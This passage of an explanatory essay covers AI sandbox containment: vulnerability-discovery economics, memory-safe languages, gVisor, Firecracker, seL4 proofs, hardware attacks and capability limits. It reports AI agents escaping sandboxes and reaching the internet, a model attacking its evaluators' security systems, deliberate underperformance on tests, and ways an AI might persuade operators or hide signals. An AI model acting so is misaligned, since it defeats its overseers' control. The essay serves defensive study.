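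That reply supports Mozilla's claim that people will be able to understand the bugs, but it doesn't show that defenders will find them first. Suppose a flaw depends on an interaction among ten modules. An engineer might understand a full explanation in an hour but never have thought to check that combination. A later model that does check it would have an advantage over all earlier searchers.

### The proof-of-work argument

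*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) treats the race between defenders and attackers mainly as a matter of money. It argues that defenders have to spend more tokens on finding exploits than attackers will. It compares this to proof of work, in which computers compete to add entries to a cryptocurrency's records by making huge numbers of guesses. More computing power allows more guesses and so gives a better chance of winning.

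Breunig's evidence is AISI's test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, each costing about $12,500, and the models AISI tested were still making progress at the largest budget. Breunig infers that a development project will need a third phase after writing and reviewing the code, in which AI models look for exploits until the money runs out. The amount of money needed will depend on the market value of an exploit, which limits what attackers will spend.

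The calculation with eight bugs supports part of this, since the attacker's prospects depended on the ratio of the two efforts. But it also suggests that spending slightly more than the attacker isn't enough, because equal effort left the attacker a 31% chance of finding a bug. The defender also has to match the combined effort of everyone who might attack. Larger budgets can keep bringing progress while each extra dollar adds less than the last. In the container escape tests by Marchand and colleagues, the budget had to double for each further few percentage points of success.

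Defenders can pool their spending too. Willison (2026), a programmer, points out that everyone who uses an open-source library can share the cost of securing it, while a company that has AI write its own replacement has to pay for the whole search itself. Breunig makes a similar case for open source but notes that attackers have more reason to spend heavily on a popular library because so many systems use it.

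A programmer who blogs as antirez rejects the comparison with proof of work. Enough guesses are certain to solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but running the same model repeatedly on the same code isn't certain to reveal a bug. Each run may take a different line of reasoning, but once the model has tried all the useful ones it is capable of, only a more intelligent model helps. In the discovery curve, this means the weaker model's *p* is zero for some bugs.

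His example is an OpenBSD bug that occurs only when several conditions combine, including a missing check and a number that overflows. In his informal tests, weak models sometimes reported one of these flaws but didn't understand how the flaws worked together. He concludes that better models and earlier access to them will decide who finds bugs first, rather than more computing power.

One bug and a few informal tests can't establish a general rule. But in HoF-Bench, the test of repeated searches described earlier, 40 passes by ten cheaper models with a security briefing also missed 11 of 95 known vulnerabilities. Both arguments are probably right about different bugs, since more spending finds the ones a model can find with some luck, and a better model can find some that a weaker model can't.

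An AI developer's situation also differs from the one Breunig describes because, when a model searches its own sandbox for holes, the developer pays for both the attack and the defense. No market price limits how much the model spends, but the developer can set its token budget.

### New code, failed fixes and slow updates

Real developers keep adding code, whereas the race so far had an unchanging program and perfect repairs. Most of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported came from recent changes. Suppose a project adds ten vulnerabilities a month, and each lasts three months on average before somebody fixes it. The software then contains about 30 at any time. If better search cuts that average to a week, the number falls to two or three. It reaches zero only if the project stops adding vulnerabilities or catches them all before release.

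Readers of LWN's post disagreed about who gains most from this. One, josh, expected attackers to find and exploit flaws in newly released code much faster, so he wanted languages and tools that remove whole categories of mistakes. Another, jorgegv, replied that developers can run the same inexpensive scanners before release. Both can be right, since a project that scans its code before release gains an advantage over one that doesn't.

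Even a small share of failed fixes can help attackers. If one in ten of the defender's repairs in the eight-bug example leaves the bug exploitable, an attacker who matches the defender's effort can expect to find twice as many exploitable bugs, about 0.67 instead of 0.33. For an attacker who makes only 1,000 attempts, the expected number rises from 0.005 to about 0.18. Defenders usually find the easiest bugs first, so a failed repair tends to leave a bug that even weak attackers can find.

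Even a perfect fix doesn't protect a machine until somebody installs it. In the data Lohn and Jackson use, about half of all vulnerabilities were patched on half of the affected systems within roughly 100 days. At the installation rate their model assumes, about 8% of systems still lack the fix after a year. Spring points out that attackers can study a security update to learn what it repairs, then attack systems that don't have it. A defender's discovery can therefore help attackers for a while. Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster installation could matter more than automating either exploits or fixes.

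Finding flaws faster can add to the backlog of unfixed ones. The Arizona State team found vulnerabilities more quickly than it could report them with proper analysis and proposed fixes, according to the blog WeLiveSecurity. The blog warns that companies may leave more software unpatched or install updates without testing them.

A company that runs its own AI sandbox can update it without waiting for millions of customers to install a patch, but it still has to do so promptly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a container through a kernel flaw that was already public.

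### Whether discovery will decline

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, people disagreed about what the surge in discoveries meant. Forrester (2026), a research company, asked whether the industry was facing a "vulnpocalypse" or clearing a backlog of flaws that AI can now find easily. IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) reports that David Weston of Microsoft warned at Black Hat that critical vulnerabilities were becoming less rare.

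WeLiveSecurity argues that there is a backlog of undiscovered vulnerabilities, because people have written an enormous amount of software over the past 30 years and there were never enough human researchers to search it all. AI might eventually finish searching this old code. After that, only better models would find new vulnerabilities in it, and developers would search new programs before releasing them. The blog's author admits that this may be "misplaced optimism".

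The figures available at the time showed no overall decline. WeLiveSecurity reports that Microsoft's monthly security updates covered 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. But these figures don't show whether defenders are clearing a finite backlog or facing an endless supply, because the numbers would be high at first in either case.

Another result from the same period also fits both theories. According to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), an automated system spent two months searching 3,915 open-source projects. It confirmed 14,090 flaws, and people had already reported only 0.6% of them. The small overlap with known flaws might mean that a great many remain, or that nobody had searched most of these projects carefully before.

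In Lohn and Jackson's formula, the total number of vulnerabilities found levels off only if the rate of discovery falls faster than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. The rate for human bounty hunters has fallen more slowly than 1/*n*. Lohn and Jackson suggest that more creative AI systems might likewise keep finding new vulnerabilities rather than run out.

Monthly totals can't show whether vulnerabilities are running out, because they combine old code, new code and several generations of models. A better test would be to run the same model repeatedly on an unchanged program until it finds almost nothing new, then run a stronger model on the same code. If each new model finds fewer additional vulnerabilities than the last, the program is probably running out of them. If each new model still finds many, a clean result from the current model offers little protection against the next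 one.

### The defender's advantages

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code of their own software, while attackers of closed-source software often have only the compiled program. Spring notes that source code often makes verification easier, though he calls the advantage small. This advantage disappears for open-source software, including the Linux kernel, on which many containers depend.

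Defenders may also get new models first, as selected organizations did with Mythos Preview. In the eight-bug example, when the defender used the better method first, the number of bugs an attacker could expect to find with equal effort fell from 1.3 to 0.33. A head start helps only if defenders use the time to search and then install the fixes, and it ends when attackers get a model of similar strength.

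The defender's greatest advantage over an attacker is being able to change the software. The defender can delete a risky feature, add another layer of defense or rewrite a component to eliminate a whole class of bugs. These changes can remove vulnerabilities that nobody has found.

First access helps a defender less when the attacker is the new model itself. A developer can search a sandbox with its previous model before putting the new one in, but if the new model is better at searching, it may find holes that the previous one missed. To search with the new model, the developer must first run it in a sandbox that only weaker models have checked. The problem repeats during training because the model keeps changing while it works in the sandbox. A later version might find a hole on its first day that an early version had missed for weeks.

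## Sandboxes built to have fewer holes

Fixing holes one at a time leaves a defender exposed to anyone who searches harder or differently. Developers can instead build a sandbox in which whole classes of hole can't occur. In the discovery curve, this sets *p* to zero for every hole in those classes, whoever is searching. Developers can move toward this by using languages that prevent certain mistakes, reducing the amount of code that has to be correct, and proving mathematically that the code does what it should.

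### Memory-safe languages

Most kernels and browsers are written largely in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory that it has already released or that belongs to another piece of data. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this. Rust's compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and a running Rust program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. The bug remains, but an attacker can usually only use it to crash the program.

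The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 as Google adopted Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The usual share across the industry is 70%. Google concentrated on writing new code in Rust, and new code was also the main source of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported.

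Vander Stoep, who works at Google, estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In about 5 million lines of Rust, Google has found one, or 0.2 per million. An estimate based on one case is imprecise, but even if the Rust code had five more undiscovered vulnerabilities, its density would still be over 800 times lower. Both figures count only known vulnerabilities, and people have had longer to search the C and C++ code. That may explain part of the difference, but hardly a factor of hundreds.

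The one Rust vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, a library for decoding images, and could have let data overflow the memory set aside for it. Rust normally prevents this, but an operating system has to do some things that the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware. Programmers mark the code for these as "unsafe", and it makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Google fixed the bug before release. Android's memory allocator would have made the bug impossible to exploit anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with off-limits areas, and a program crashes if data overflows into one.

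More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety bugs, and Vander Stoep doesn't break them down by type. Rust can't check whether a program grants the right permissions, so a browser's broker process can approve a request that its policy should have refused, whatever language it is written in.

Sandboxes also still depend on a lot of old code. Chromium has replaced its decoders for PNG images and web fonts with Rust versions, but Android only recently got its first production Linux kernel driver in Rust. *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (Catanzaro, 2026) suggests AI scanning as another way to deal with such code. Catanzaro works on GNOME, a Linux desktop written mainly in unsafe languages. He used to think its developers were bound to fail at security, but now considers scanning a "magic fairy wand solution". Scanning is quicker than rewriting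 a desktop, but it removes only the bugs that the current model can detect, whereas a memory-safe language also protects against memory bugs that only a later model would find.

### A smaller trusted base

A sandbox's trusted base is the hardware and software that must work correctly to keep a program contained. A smaller trusted base has fewer places for a hole. At OpenBSD's density of about one reported vulnerability per 30,000 new or changed lines, a million lines would contain about 33 vulnerabilities, and 10,000 lines would contain about 0.33 on average. A narrower interface also helps, because a contained program can reach a flaw only through a request it can make.

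A container does poorly on both counts. Its trusted base includes the host's whole kernel, and it can make most system calls unless an administrator blocks them. Marchand and colleagues cite surveys that catalog over 200 weaknesses in containers and the software around them. raesene (2022) concludes in *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* that Linux containers provide some isolation but perhaps not enough for higher-risk programs. Microsoft doesn't regard its own ordinary Windows containers as a security barrier.

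gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary process with few rights. It handles the program's system calls itself and asks the host's kernel for only a limited selection of services. Google wrote it in Go, another memory-safe language. A program that takes control of gVisor's kernel still needs a second flaw to get control of the host. In return, programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some don't run at all.

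Amazon developed Firecracker to run very small virtual machines for its cloud services. A conventional hypervisor may imitate dozens of devices, including some that hardly anyone uses anymore, and a contained program can attack the code for each one. Firecracker imitates only a handful, and Amazon wrote it in Rust.

| Design | What handles the program's system calls | What the program can attack on the host |
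|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Every system call that the settings allow |
| gVisor | A separate kernel that runs as an ordinary process | That kernel, then the limited set of system calls it makes |
| Firecracker | A complete kernel inside a virtual machine | A few imitated devices and the host's virtualization code |

This comparison helps explain the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to use at least a virtual machine. The Centre also published guidance on container security in February 2024. According to LexisNexis (2024), it covers using only trusted software, running containers safely and protecting the data they can access. These measures prevent many configuration mistakes but don't make the shared kernel any smaller.

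Marchand and colleagues report that large companies that run AI models for customers typically use designs like gVisor or Firecracker. Much open-source software for AI agents, and many tools that developers run on their own computers, still use standard containers because these are fast and compatible with more programs.

Even a virtual machine doesn't separate a program from the host completely. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of virtual machines and containers, points out that a virtual machine may itself run as a process on the host or as part of the host's kernel. Firecracker relies on the virtualization code in the host's Linux kernel, so a flaw in that code can be a hole in the sandbox.

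### Proving that the code is correct

If the trusted base is small enough, its developers can try to prove that it has no bugs. They write a specification, a precise mathematical description of what the program should do, and prove that the code follows it. A proof checker verifies every step.

The developers of seL4 did this for an operating system kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the most basic jobs and leaves others, such as controlling a network card, to ordinary programs. The seL4 project lists four things that its proofs establish, though not for every type of processor:

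- The C code does exactly what the specification describes and nothing more. This rules out whole classes of error, including overflows and the use of invalid memory addresses.
- The machine code does what the C code prescribes, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- A program can't change another program's data, interfere with its resources or learn its secrets without authorization.
- The system starts up with exactly the access rights that its developers chose.

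These conclusions hold only if the assumptions behind them are true. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the main ones:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of startup code are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches properly.
- The hardware works as its makers describe, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No device other than the processor writes to memory directly, or any that does behaves properly.
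- The developers have identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory access to work normally. The proof checker can't tell whether they missed one.
- Programs can leak secrets only through channels that the model of the hardware includes. The project knows that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

The seL4 project argues that checking a short list like this takes much less work than checking thousands of lines of code. It reports that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 verified lines since the developers completed the main proof in 2009. People have since found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the startup code, and defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as those for several processor cores or for virtual machines on Intel processors.

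The defects in virtual machine support matter for AI sandboxes. Most software that an AI agent uses needs an operating system such as Linux, so an operator would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. On an Intel processor, the sandbox's security would then depend on code that the proofs don't cover.

Proofs also take experts a lot of work, which is one reason most software has none. Language models could reduce this work, because the checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, so nobody has to trust the model. But a person would still have to check that the specification describes what the sandbox's owner wants.

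### Searching for bugs in verified software

If part of a system has been proved correct, nobody should find a bug in that part, however hard they search. Two groups of researchers tested this.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, studied compilers, the programs that turn C code into machine code. Almost every sandbox depends on a compiler, and they mention a case in which one opened a hole in Native Client, Google's sandbox for running compiled programs in a browser. After a routine change to Native Client's source code, a safety check contained an expression with no defined meaning in C, so the compiler was allowed to turn the check into an instruction that does nothing.

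Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a fuzzer that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

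One of these compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original C program. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in a part the proof didn't cover, which prepares the source code for translation. Two more problems came from a specification of the PowerPC processor that left out a limit on the size of a number. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage of translation, where all the other compilers had bugs. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to more of the code where the six bugs were.

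Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran two million more random programs through newer versions of CompCert and found no wrong translations. This is limited evidence because GCC and Clang, two unverified compilers, made only one error between them on the same programs, although Regehr had turned off their optimizations, where many compiler bugs occur. Csmith did find cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error, but these don't contradict the proof, which covers only the code that CompCert produces.

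Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They reviewed the code, ran tests and simulated network and disk failures. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. One let a client of Verdi hide extra commands inside an ordinary request.
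- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and it still passed verification. Its developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this.

In more than eight months, the researchers found no errors in how the systems carried out their protocols, the rules by which the servers agree on the data, although they looked specifically for such errors and mature unverified systems have many. But one of the 11 connection bugs also involved verified code. A function that Verdi's tools had generated from a proved version could run out of memory and crash, because the proof did not cover memory limits.

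Three prototypes and one compiler are a small sample, but the results agree with seL4's record. Search found bugs in unproved code, specifications and tools, and almost none in what the proofs covered. The searches also predate current AI models. If the proofs are sound, a stronger searcher won't find more bugs in the proved parts, but it may find more in the unproved code, specifications and tools.

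Some claims of verification cover much less, because engineers often verify only a design and then write the program separately. Antithesis, which sells software testing, warns that such a program is only as reliable as the assumptions of the people or language models that wrote it.

### Holes in the hardware

Spectre and Rowhammer are two attacks that work even if a sandbox's software follows its specification perfectly.

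Spectre, disclosed in 2018, affects processors that save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program's output is still correct. But the discarded instructions may have changed what is in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can detect the change by timing its own memory accesses, and so work out secrets it has no permission to read. A proof that the kernel follows its specification remains true during such an attack. The secrets leak through timing, which seL4's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover.

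Rowhammer violates the assumption that the hardware works correctly. In some memory chips, accessing one row of cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighboring rows. A flipped bit in the tables that control memory access can give a program access to the kernel's memory. In 2015, Google researchers used Rowhammer to escape from Native Client.

A safer language or a smaller kernel doesn't remove these holes. Software changes can make the attacks harder, though they often reduce speed, and a complete repair may require new hardware. *The Ideal Versus the Real* notes that even virtual machines share the processor, cache and memory of the computer they run on. Giving an AI system its own computer therefore protects everyone else's data from this kind of leak.

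An optimizer could in principle use a hardware effect without understanding it, much as the circuit that evolved into a radio receiver picked up signals from nearby computers. Marchand and colleagues excluded hardware attacks from their escape tests, so their results don't show how well language models can find them or carry them out.

### What a stronger searcher can still reach

A better-built sandbox leaves a defender with less to search. Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs in code that typically came to a few hundred lines per system, a tiny fraction of what the system relied on. Once they knew where to look, they built a testing tool that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A defender who has proved most of a sandbox correct can concentrate fuzzers and AI models on the rest, and has a much better chance of finding nearly every hole there.

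A searcher can also look for mistakes in the specification, which don't show up as errors in the code. OpenAI's package service had a shared account that let agents leave one another files. If the specification had included that account, a proof that the service followed the specification would still have succeeded.

Wrong settings, the easiest weaknesses for models to exploit in SandboxEscapeBench, can also make a security proof inapplicable. seL4's security guarantees don't hold if an administrator gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory. The proof about startup covers this only if the developers correctly describe the access rights in advance.

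People are also part of a sandbox's defenses, because they install updates, respond to alerts and decide what the contained system may use. A capable model might persuade an operator to share a password or open a connection. Marchand and colleagues did not test persuasion, and proofs about a kernel do not cover it.

The trusted base also includes any outside service the contained system can contact, if a flaw in that service would give the system more access. A bug-free kernel would not have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet, because they reached it through the package service.

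## Limiting what the contained system can do

Suppose a sandbox has ten holes, and its operator finds and fixes seven. The other three do no harm if the system inside is too weak to find them, has no tool that can reach them, or stops running before it gets to them. A capability limit aims for one of these outcomes by restricting what the system can do or try, without strengthening the sandbox itself. The case for such limits is that if nobody can find every hole, safety has to depend on the system being unable to find or use the ones that are left.

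### From capability control to safety cases

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which tries to shape its goals. A summary published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, lists four forms of capability control. Boxing confines the AI, incentive design gives it reasons to behave, stunting keeps it weak, and tripwires shut it down at signs of danger. Bostrom wanted safeguards in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to restrain.

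In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) reported that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtual machine product they checked. They thought defenders could probably fix all the flaws that humans could find, but saw no reason to expect such products to contain a smarter-than-human AI. They therefore recommended containment only as a way to test AI systems while researchers look for better methods.

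Developers have since begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four groups and compares them to reasons to believe a person won't steal a diamond. The person may be an infant (inability), be in jail (control) or be unwilling to steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

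An inability argument requires these steps:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways the system could cause serious harm if nobody restricted it.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safer tests that the system would have to pass if it were able to carry out any of those plans.
3. Developers train the system on human solutions to the tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary testing didn't bring out.
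4. If the system still fails, the developers argue that it will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as they use it, and that the red team hasn't overlooked a better plan.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, works out such an argument for hacking. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar one based on developers' existing safety rules, but does not claim it would be enough even for near-term systems.

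By this classification, only a lack of skill supports an inability argument. Limits on tools, networks and computing time count as control because they depend on the system's surroundings. They may no longer hold if the system escapes, since it could then gain an internet connection, for example. A system that lacks the skill to do harm would still be harmless outside.

### Fewer attempts

The simplest limit is a cap on attempts or tokens. If the number of holes found grows with the logarithm of effort, cutting the budget to a tenth lowers that number by only a fixed amount, about one bug in the eight-bug program.

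A cap is more effective if the defender has searched first. In the earlier race on that program, the defender had already made 100,000 attempts and fixed everything it found. Cutting the contained system's budget from 10 million attempts to 1 million only lowers its chance of finding a remaining bug from 98% to 76%, while cutting it from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers that chance from 4.5% to 0.5%. A cap therefore works best when it keeps the system's search far smaller than the defender's. It works less well against a searcher with a better method.

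The cap has to apply to all runs together. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs in which Anthropic's model searched OpenBSD for vulnerabilities, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious bug cost less than $50, so only a very low cap per run would have stopped it. A total cap of ten runs probably would have prevented the discovery. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of finding the bug, ten runs would find it about 1% of the time. Agents that share discoveries, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, also need a limit for the whole group.

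OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model that persists through long runs has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not detected. The company later restored limited access, with new tests and monitoring of whole runs.

### Fewer tools and no network

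Removing a tool or connection sets *p* to zero for every hole the system could reach only through it, however skilled the system is. A model that can only write text can't make system calls, so it can't exploit a kernel flaw unless somebody runs what it writes. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had network access and instructions to attack, and it carried out multi-stage attacks on networks. Without that access, it could not have reached those machines.

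After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the other uses one by one. It could hardly have kept code execution off for long, because a coding agent needs to run programs to test its work.

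By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers: sandboxes that restrict a model's permissions, virtual machines around them, and network controls that disconnect the whole group of computers from the internet.

Blocking a connection with software is less secure than having no connection, because the software can have vulnerabilities too. OpenAI had its own agents attack the new barriers. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and incorrect settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and says it found no route that agents could trivially use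 while hiding from its monitors.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had recognized the error as a security flaw or released a new version.

Physically disconnecting the computers would close all these routes to the internet, but Babcock and colleagues point out that it would not stop an AI from falsifying its test results, interfering with the monitoring or making lasting changes to the hardware.

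### Narrow outputs

A system can also do harm through its answers, for example by persuading an operator to open a connection. Babcock and colleagues' strictest level of containment limits the system to a few yes/no answers, which the container securely shuffles before anyone sees them. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million messages, which is less information than three characters of ordinary text. A message of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 answers. A few yes/no answers therefore leave practically no room for persuasion or code.

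Babcock and colleagues suggest that the system could still communicate by varying its power use in a pattern or hiding messages in images it produces. The greater problem is that a model limited to twenty yes/no answers can't write software or do most of what people want from it. Babcock and colleagues expect developers in a competitive field to reject such measures, because anyone who used them would fall behind.

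### Less hacking skill

Developers could also try to make a model that is bad at hacking. Babcock and colleagues propose withholding information such as cybersecurity books and manuals for the software the AI runs on. They consider this more practical than keeping secrets from ordinary attackers, since researchers control everything a contained AI learns from. But language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and the models in SandboxEscapeBench may already have known published exploits for the planted weaknesses.

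Withholding facts may not be enough. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute these skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. If they are right, making a model much worse at hacking may also make it worse at programming. But their explanation of how one model gained these skills doesn't show that a deliberate attempt to suppress them would fail.

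Using a weaker model is a more reliable way to limit skill. In SandboxEscapeBench, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, escaped much less often than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. An operator who needs an agent only for simple tasks can accept the loss of ability.

Training can also change what a model tries to do while leaving its skills intact. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests based on the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. In these tests, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra, a more capable hacker, never did.

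These results are evidence of trustworthiness rather than inability. OpenAI designed and ran the simulations itself, and a model might behave differently in other situations. Even if a model makes no attempt in a hundred such tests, its true rate of attempts could be almost 3%.

### Restricted release

A company can also restrict who may use a model. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that a primary reason for Mythos Preview's limited release was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks.

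OpenAI ties access to the levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

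On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. In an expert-led assessment, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in a JavaScript engine, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown ones.

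OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but give its advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers at first, and later to defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to selected customers of a separate program for authorized security work. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the model helped build exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of which were previously unknown.

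For other users, OpenAI relies partly on refusals. When OpenAI tested whether the model could be tricked into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, other safeguards also check conversations, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse.

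Refusals and customer access rules don't necessarily restrict a model when the company uses it internally. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability with the access that Daybreak Blue members get, and it ran the ExploitGym-based tests without the normal safeguards against hacking. Testers have to relax these limits to learn what a model can do. The known escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened during training or testing, when customer rules made no difference.

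### Training pauses in 2026

A model that isn't running can't search for holes, so a pause is the strictest capability limit. OpenAI used several in 2026:

| Start | What OpenAI stopped | End |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack in July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| After the same attack | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | August 28 |
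| August | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Separately for each task, as it met the rules |
| September 20 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | October 1 |

OpenAI imposed the August restrictions after measuring Astra's capabilities, not after an escape. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

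OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a wrong setting to gain limited internet access. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. A pause gives engineers time to fix a sandbox, but the next model run inside it can still find flaws they missed.

### Tests that miss an ability

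Limits based on a model's measured ability fail if the measurement is too low. Clymer and colleagues note that a model may do much better with different instructions or supporting software, and that an advanced model might deliberately perform badly. They recommend training models on the test tasks to bring out hidden abilities, but this can fail if a model could solve a task in a way the training examples don't show.

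They also recommend a margin of safety. If a model can't manage much easier versions of a dangerous task, a modest error in the test matters less. This is reasonable for a finished model, but the margin can disappear with the next one. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In one experiment it turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview a month later, the new model succeeded 181 times.

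Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong for today's weaker systems but poorly suited to more powerful ones. They argue that an AI able to automate half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. They expect control arguments to last longer because a red team knows the safeguards, can try repeatedly and can use AI.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both kinds will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, and that developers will then have to argue that the systems are trustworthy. OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra has the skill to break out of well-protected software, so OpenAI can no longer argue otherwise. Its case for Astra's safety now rests on restrictions, monitoring and the model's behavior.

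### Costs and competitors

These limits also add expense and disrupt work. OpenAI says its stricter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, on top of that work. It also warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

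Babcock and colleagues worry that a researcher who finds a restriction too inconvenient will disable something important to get around it. They therefore want measures that add little burden, such as ordinary virtual machines and firewalls, for weak systems, and moderately burdensome ones, such as live supervision, for systems that might approach human ability. This reduces the burden, but only if developers correctly judge how capable each system is.

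A careful developer may also fall behind a careless one. *Superintelligence 13*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and an unrestricted AI could then overtake it. It compares capability control to slowing AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution but isn't a solution itself.

If open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the leading models within months, restricting the release of the leading models will stop protecting anyone soon after. Carlini and colleagues expect similar abilities to become widely available, though they don't say when. The head start Anthropic gave defenders was too short for some of them, because most of the flaws it had reported to outside maintainers were still unfixed seven months later.

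This objection is much weaker against limits on the contained system itself. A model without a network connection stays disconnected even if another company publishes an equally capable model. People who run open-weight models can apply the same limits, although nobody can make them do so.

### Raising security with capability

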